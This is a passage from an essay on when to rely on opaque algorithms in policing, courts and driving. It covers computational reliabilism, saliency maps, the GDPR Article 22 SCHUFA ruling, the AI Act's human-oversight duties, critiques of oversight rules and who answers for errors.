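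### Relying on a process nobody can follow

Understanding how a machine works could give people a reason to trust it. If engineers know that a car's radar measures speed in the same way on every road, they don't need to test it on every road. But they can rarely explain a whole neural network in this way. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to someone who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. He calls it essentially opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

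A system can be hard to understand without being secret. If a company published its proprietary risk tool, a defendant's lawyer could check the arithmetic. But no lawyer could trace how the millions of numbers in a large published neural network lead from a photograph to a match. Geirhos and colleagues note that researchers can inspect every parameter of a network and still struggle to understand its behaviour.

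Partial understanding of a system is still useful, particularly for finding reasons not to rely on it. People could see the danger in a rule that withheld hard braking for one second without understanding all of Uber's software, but it is much harder to show that no such danger remains.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can be justified in believing an opaque computer's results without following each step. Their position, computational reliabilism, holds that a result deserves belief if a reliable process produced it. They developed the idea for scientific simulations and list four sources of evidence that a process is reliable:

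- checks that the software does what its designers intended, and that its results fit the world;
- tests of whether the results hold up when conditions or assumptions change;
- the history of similar methods, including their failures;
- the judgement of experts in the field.

Testing a system can reveal faults that a count of its successes may miss. Comparing the Dutch OxRec software with its intended formulas would have exposed the swapped formulas, even before anyone knew how many offenders had been rearrested. Varying the lighting in test photographs can also reveal a weakness that has not yet appeared in a police force's own cases.

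One objection to reliabilism is that the same result can be described as coming from many processes. A match can come from "this program", "this program with blurred pictures" or "this program with blurred pictures of older women", and each may have a different error rate. Reliabilism doesn't specify which of them a detective should use. The narrowest one with enough data is a sensible choice, but that leaves room for argument in the unusual cases where the answer matters most.

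The theory also applies less well to neural networks than to simulations. A physicist simulating a bridge can check her program against equations that describe how bridges bend, but no equation specifies what makes two photographs show the same person. Engineers can check that a face recognition network runs as written, but they have to judge its results mainly by testing.

A developer may have excellent evidence that its program is reliable but refuse to share it. A detective who uses the program then has only the developer's word to rely on, and an accused person has even less. Reliability can justify believing a result, but it may not be enough to justify acting on that result against someone. A man who was in Nebraska on the day of a crime is entitled to have police check that, however reliable the software usually is.

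### What explanations add

An explanation of a result could help someone decide whether to rely on it in a particular case, which an average accuracy rate cannot do. Some programs, for example, produce a heat map that colours the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the result. If the map highlighted a watermark instead of a face, a detective would have good reason to reject the match.

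A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a program's answer, can look plausible and still be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues destroyed what trained networks had learned by scrambling their parameters, and found that some kinds of map hardly changed. Those maps showed outlines in the picture more than the reasons for the answer. Even an accurate map that highlights the eyes doesn't show what the program measured there, and a detective may assume that the program relied on the same features she noticed.

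A useful test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict the system's mistakes. If detectives who see heat maps are no better at spotting false matches than detectives who don't, any reassurance they take from the maps is unfounded.

### Institutions, dogs and machine witnesses

Most users can't examine this evidence themselves, so they depend on institutions to do it for them. An airline passenger, for example, relies on engineers and regulators who would face consequences if they lied about the engine. Trust in Baier's sense applies to these institutions, because they can honour or betray the people who depend on them.

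An institution's oversight is a good reason to rely on a machine only if the institution can get evidence of how the machine performs and act on it. Britain's data protection regulator could not protect anyone from the bias in the national face search while police withheld the test results from it. The National Physical Laboratory's published tests are more useful because outsiders can compare the results with how police use the software.

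Courts already accept evidence from police dogs, which they cannot question. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a police dog alerted at the door of Clayton Harris's truck, and the officer searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine. Florida's highest court required records of how often the dog had been wrong in the field, but the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that as a fixed requirement. It held that a dog's good performance in a certification or training programme can be enough reason to rely on its alert, as long as the defendant can challenge the evidence.

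The Court preferred controlled tests partly because field records for dogs are ambiguous. If an officer finds no drugs, the dog may have been wrong, or it may have smelled drugs that someone had since removed. This argument is weaker for face recognition. If an alibi proves that the suspect is not the man in the photograph, the match was wrong. Police could learn a good deal from recording such cases, so a court has more reason to ask for field records for a face search than for a dog.

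Dogs also show why a perceiver should be tested together with the person who uses it. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) asked 18 handlers to search rooms with their dogs and told them that the rooms might contain drugs or explosives. The rooms contained neither, but handlers reported at least one alert in 123 of 144 searches, and more often at places where the researchers had led them to expect a scent. The researchers could not tell whether the dogs had picked up cues from their handlers or the handlers had reported alerts that never happened. The results of a face search likewise depend on the detective who runs it.

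In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the legal scholar Andrea Roth considers how courts should handle evidence produced by machines. Lawyers can cross-examine a human witness about her eyesight, memory and reasons for lying, but a program cannot take an oath or answer questions. A flaw in its design can still mislead a jury as badly as a dishonest witness can. Roth suggests other safeguards, including testing the program before trial, access to its software, and disclosure of its output on other occasions.

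For a face search, access could mean giving the defence the original photograph, the threshold and the full candidate list. A lawyer could then run the search again with a slightly different crop. If her client dropped from first place to fortieth, the jury would learn that the match depended on how the photograph was cropped, which questioning the detective could not reveal. Such access lets someone with a reason to find mistakes look for them, even though it doesn't make the network understandable.

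### When different mistakes are useful

A machine that perceives differently from people fails in ways that are harder to predict, but its agreement with a detective can also be more informative, because the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose two observers are each right 90% of the time when deciding whether two photographs show the same person. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of pairs, and their shared answer will be right about 98.8% of the time. If their errors overlap, with an error consistency of 0.5, they will agree on 91% of pairs, but their shared answer will be right only about 94% of the time.

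In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) compared how well people and algorithms match faces. Professional examiners and other participants rated 20 difficult pairs of photographs on a scale from certainly the same person to certainly different people. The researchers measured how often a matching pair would get a higher rating than a non-matching one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The typical examiner scored 0.93 and the best algorithm 0.96. When the researchers averaged one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's, the typical score was 1, higher than when they combined two examiners' ratings.

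The combination could still fail, since its perfect score came from just 20 pairs, but later work on other kinds of picture supports the general idea. Steyvers and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, found that combining a person with a program could beat combining two people or two programs, as long as neither partner was much less accurate. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that machines tend to share one another's mistakes, and that a suitable combination of human and machine did better than any two machines.

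The examiners in Phillips's study judged the faces without seeing the algorithm's answers. In the experiments where people saw a system's answer before making their final decision, they usually did worse than the system alone. A police force that wants to benefit from both the examiner and the program should therefore record the examiner's rating before the examiner sees the program's score, then combine the two by a fixed rule.

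Even then, the gain may be smaller in a database search than with ordinary pairs, because a close lookalike can fool both the examiner and the software. Their errors are then related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than one would expect from the 98.8% figure.

Car designers can apply the same principle to sensors, since a moving car can't wait for a person's rating. A camera can detect the colour of a traffic light but works poorly in the dark, lidar can measure distance at night, and radar works better in fog. An object that one sensor misses may still show up on another. Using several sensors helps more when one fails than when the software misinterprets what they detect, as Uber's did in Tempe.

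## Legal duties to keep a human in charge, and who answers for errors

Tests of a machine's reliability cannot settle who should decide or who must answer for a mistake. The two main strategies legislators have tried are forbidding or limiting decisions that a machine makes alone and requiring people to oversee machines that assist them. The European Union has adopted both.

### Decisions a machine makes alone

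Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision.

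The word "solely" seems to give companies an easy way round the rule: software produces a score and an employee signs the refusal. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered a similar arrangement in the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

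In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court applied three conditions: there must be a decision, a machine must make it alone, and it must significantly affect the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. For the third condition, it relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient.

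The court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap. If scoring counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of the score's logic. The bank might owe her one, but banks generally don't know how the score works.

This test looks at who makes the decision in practice. The bank had the formal authority to lend, but a low score nearly always led to a refusal, so the court placed the legal duties on the company that produced the score. As the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the argument depends on a factual finding about what banks do. An agency's score could therefore count as a decision when it goes to a bank that nearly always follows it, but would not at a bank that often ignores it.

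Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position can still produce credit scores, but only if one of the three exceptions applies. The German court doubted that national law provided one, because that law regulated how scores are used, not how they are produced.

### Evidence that a score decides

Banks, like judges, can agree with a score without being influenced by it. Suppose two banks each refuse 97% of applicants with low scores, and each then asks some staff to judge the same files with the score hidden.

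| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when staff see the low score | 97% | 97% |
| Refused when staff don't see it | 90% | 30% |
| Influence of the score | 7 points | 67 points |

The first bank's staff would have refused most of these people anyway. "Draws strongly" describes the second bank much better, yet the finding that satisfied the CJEU would look the same for both. A claimant may not be able to offer stronger evidence, since she has no access to the bank's files. A regulator could ask for more, such as a blind review of a few hundred files, the number of outputs that staff changed in each direction, and any rule that penalises staff for departing from the score.

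The GDPR does not cover criminal investigations. A separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, contains a similar ban on solely automated decisions by police and criminal justice authorities, again with an exception for decisions that the law authorises with safeguards. If courts read it as the CJEU read Article 22, the ban could well cover Spain's VioGén system, because officers rarely changed the computed risk level in the 2014 study. Under the same test, the scores in Dane County, Wisconsin, would fall well outside the ban, because seeing them changed few of the judge's decisions.

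For a face search, the useful evidence would be the share of arrests in which police had only the match and their own comparison of the pictures. The federal judge in Alain Osorio's lawsuit applied a similar idea when he held that a detective may not leave the assessment of probable cause to AI.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of GDPR amendments that would change Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early draft of the member states' response in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the draft appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament should settle its position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and Parliament and the member states must then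 negotiate a final text.

### Machines that assist

The EU's AI Act sets oversight duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in biometrics, policing and the courts. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. They can build safeguards into the product, or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to

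- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it safely to a halt.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names a psychological bias, automation bias, which is unusual for a law. But making people aware of the bias is a modest goal, since awareness achieved little in Linda Skitka's flight experiments. The article also requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but sets no test of whether they do.

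The strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

A second person checking each match could catch some of the errors the first one misses. In Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, students failed to reject 52% of wrong "same" labels and wrongly rejected 15% of right ones. As a rough estimate, two such people judging independently would both accept about 27% of wrong matches (0.52 × 0.52), but only about 72% of right ones (0.85 × 0.85). The real gain would probably be smaller, since a close lookalike can fool both of them, and it could nearly disappear if the second person knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match.

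The Act does not clearly prevent that. An explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two people who check a match. The detective who ran the search could therefore confirm her own result and pass it to a colleague at the next desk for the second check.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This includes police use, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

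None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them a few days before. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as biometrics, law enforcement and justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the December 2027 date. These duties largely don't cover cars, because the EU has to write the Act's requirements into its vehicle rules separately.

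The Omnibus also weakened organisations' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, a duty that oversight depends on. Organisations now need only take measures to support that understanding.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on simulated pretrial and loan decisions with Yiling Chen, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that they rely on people to do things the evidence suggests they can't, such as spotting a tool's mistakes and giving its advice the right weight. He also found that, as a result, the promise of oversight makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt and lets vendors and agencies avoid answering for the harm it causes.

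The Loomis case fits his argument well. Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to use a score whose weights were secret, partly because they would read written warnings and consider other factors. The court had no evidence that the warnings would change how judges used the score.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show with empirical evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

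Such proof is feasible for face searches. A police force could give its officers several hundred past searches with known answers and count how many wrong matches and how many right ones they reject. Applying the earlier condition for useful overrides to these counts would show whether the officers' review helps. If it doesn't, the force could change the procedure or drop the tool. A similar exercise with planted errors might have shown the Dutch probation service that its advisers would not notice swapped formulas.

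Proof is much harder to get for bail. A trial would need about 15,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a change of two percentage points in an outcome that affects a quarter of defendants. That is roughly eight times as many people as the researchers analysed in Dane County. A county that demanded such proof could wait years for a tool that helps, while its judges would not have to prove anything about their own decisions. Passing a test before launch is also little evidence of how attentive people will be after months of uneventful use.

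Green's first claim is also too general. Most people in the face-matching experiments made the software's answers worse, but the judge in Dane County did better than the tool would have alone. The evidence supports his demand for testing more strongly than it supports a presumption that oversight fails.

### Reasons, appeals and someone to blame

Human review has purposes besides catching errors, and a critic who measures only accuracy misses them. A judge can listen to a defendant and give reasons, which the defendant can dispute and a higher court can reject. Voters or a disciplinary body can sometimes remove a judge, which they can't do to a formula.

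Listening may be the most valuable part, because it doesn't require the reviewer to be better than the machine at its own task. Suspects often know things that aren't in any database, and a detective who is poor at comparing faces can still ask a suspect where he was that day and phone his employer.

But a reviewer can provide these benefits only if she has time, information and the power to change the result. Her written reasons mean little if she followed a score she could not assess. Judges who cite scores selectively, as Esthappan found many do, may also leave an appeal court with little idea of why they ruled as they did.

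Holding someone to account can also go wrong by turning the nearest human into a "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human absorbs the blame and protects the system and its designers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which operators took much of the blame. A control room light had shown only that the system had signalled a valve to close, but the valve was stuck open.

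The AI Act could create more of these zones. Providers write instructions for the people who oversee their systems, and IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that how closely those people followed the instructions will matter if something goes wrong. A provider that tells users to verify every match carefully can describe almost any missed error as a failure to follow instructions.

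### Who has answered for errors so far

Elish's idea explains some outcomes in policing, courts and driving better than others.

In the Osorio case, Detective Ryan Kilmer faces liability. By Osorio's account, Kilmer had plenty of control, because he accepted the match, swore the complaint and could have checked the alibi before seeking an arrest. He would therefore be a poor example of a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. A department that gives its detectives face recognition without training or time for checks still shares the fault. In Detroit's settlement with a man wrongly accused of shoplifting, the city itself paid and its police changed their rules.

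In *Loomis*, almost no one was held accountable. The sentence stood, and the company kept its formula secret. American judges are generally immune from damages claims over their rulings, so the defendant, not the judge, usually bears the legal consequences of a bad score. Suing the developer has not worked well either. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment after a man released under New Jersey's pretrial system allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her claim because the tool was not a "product" under the state's product liability law.

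The Tempe crash comes closest to Elish's description. Prosecutors charged only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, although Uber's choices had made the crash more likely. But Vasquez had some control, because an attentive operator would have had time to react.

The Benavides jury put part of the fault on Tesla rather than all of it on the driver, and Tesla is appealing the verdict. Injured people have long been able to sue the maker of a defective car, which helps explain why courts have held the system's maker liable in driving cases but not in bail cases. Britain's law on driverless cars goes further by identifying a responsible company before any crash happens.

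### A right to a human, or to a better machine

Some people want a right to have a human decide, even when a machine is accurate and someone will answer for its mistakes. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejected that right as a general rule in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020).

Two of his examples support opposite conclusions about relying on human judgment. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because of a mistake in an automated background check, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. In Flint, Michigan, a machine-learning tool was very good at finding defective water pipes. The city stopped using it in 2018 under pressure from residents, and the people who took over found far fewer.

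Huq considers four grounds for a right to a human decision: that humans are more accurate overall, that people deserve to take part and offer reasons, that people judged by machines aren't given reasons or treated as individuals, and that automation harms society more widely, particularly by shifting power. He finds that none justifies a general right. He also thinks the contrast between human and machine decisions is less sharp than it looks, because people choose a machine's data and goals, so the dispute is often about when humans get involved.

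He accepts that governments should not use a machine when there is nothing suitable for it to predict, or when the decision calls for a moral judgement. For other decisions, he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and which would include due process, privacy and equality.

This would have helped Loomis more than a human signature did, because Wisconsin would have had to show that COMPAS worked on its own population. But statistical calibration isn't enough. If 20% of defendants miss court, a tool that gives every defendant a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the judge predict who will come. A tool that is equally calibrated for two groups can also make errors at different rates for each, so calibration doesn't settle which kind of equality matters.

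This right would also be hard for one person to use. Suppose a lawyer suspects that 40% of the people a tool rates at a 30% risk of rearrest are arrested again. To have a good chance of proving it, she would need to know what happened to about 170 of those people, and her client is only one of them. Huq expects a mix of litigation and regulation to enforce the right, and regulators would probably have to do most of the enforcing.

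The argument from dignity is that a person whom the state may jail is entitled to address someone who can understand her and change the outcome. Greater accuracy doesn't fully meet this objection, since someone can reasonably want to be heard even by a court that is likely to rule against her. But the objection is weaker as a case against machines because many courts that use no software also fall short of this standard. Human judges generalise from past cases too, and a bail hearing may last five minutes.

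In *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, Winter worries more about judicial independence than about fairness. His main fear is that much more capable systems could take over most judging, which would threaten the separation of powers and help authoritarian governments. He is optimistic about fairness, citing research by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained an algorithm on data about 758,027 people arrested in New York City. In simulations, it cut missed hearings and new arrests by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing missed hearings or new arrests. These results assume that courts would follow the algorithm.

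One reason to share that fear is that if a thousand judges all defer to one program, a government that wants harsher decisions may only need to change a single cut-off. If the judges decided for themselves, it would have to pressure or replace many of them, and some would resist publicly. A right to a human decision protects independence only if the humans are willing to depart from the program. A right to a calibrated machine hardly protects it at all, because a government could move the cut-off for detention without making the predictions any less accurate.

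In *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, Gentile (2026) doubts that automation can restore confidence in the courts. She argues that their authority depends on people being able to participate and contest decisions, as well as on efficiency. She also points out that courts both use these systems and rule on whether others may use them. Wisconsin's highest court was in that awkward position when it had to judge a tool that the state's trial courts relied on.

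Human judges do not necessarily allow more democratic control than algorithms. Winter argues that legislators can use algorithms to see trade-offs, such as how many more people a county would have to jail to prevent a given number of missed hearings. Judges deciding cases separately never present that choice to anyone. But the public can debate such trade-offs only if it can see the algorithms' settings, and some, such as the threshold for Britain's national face search, are still secret.
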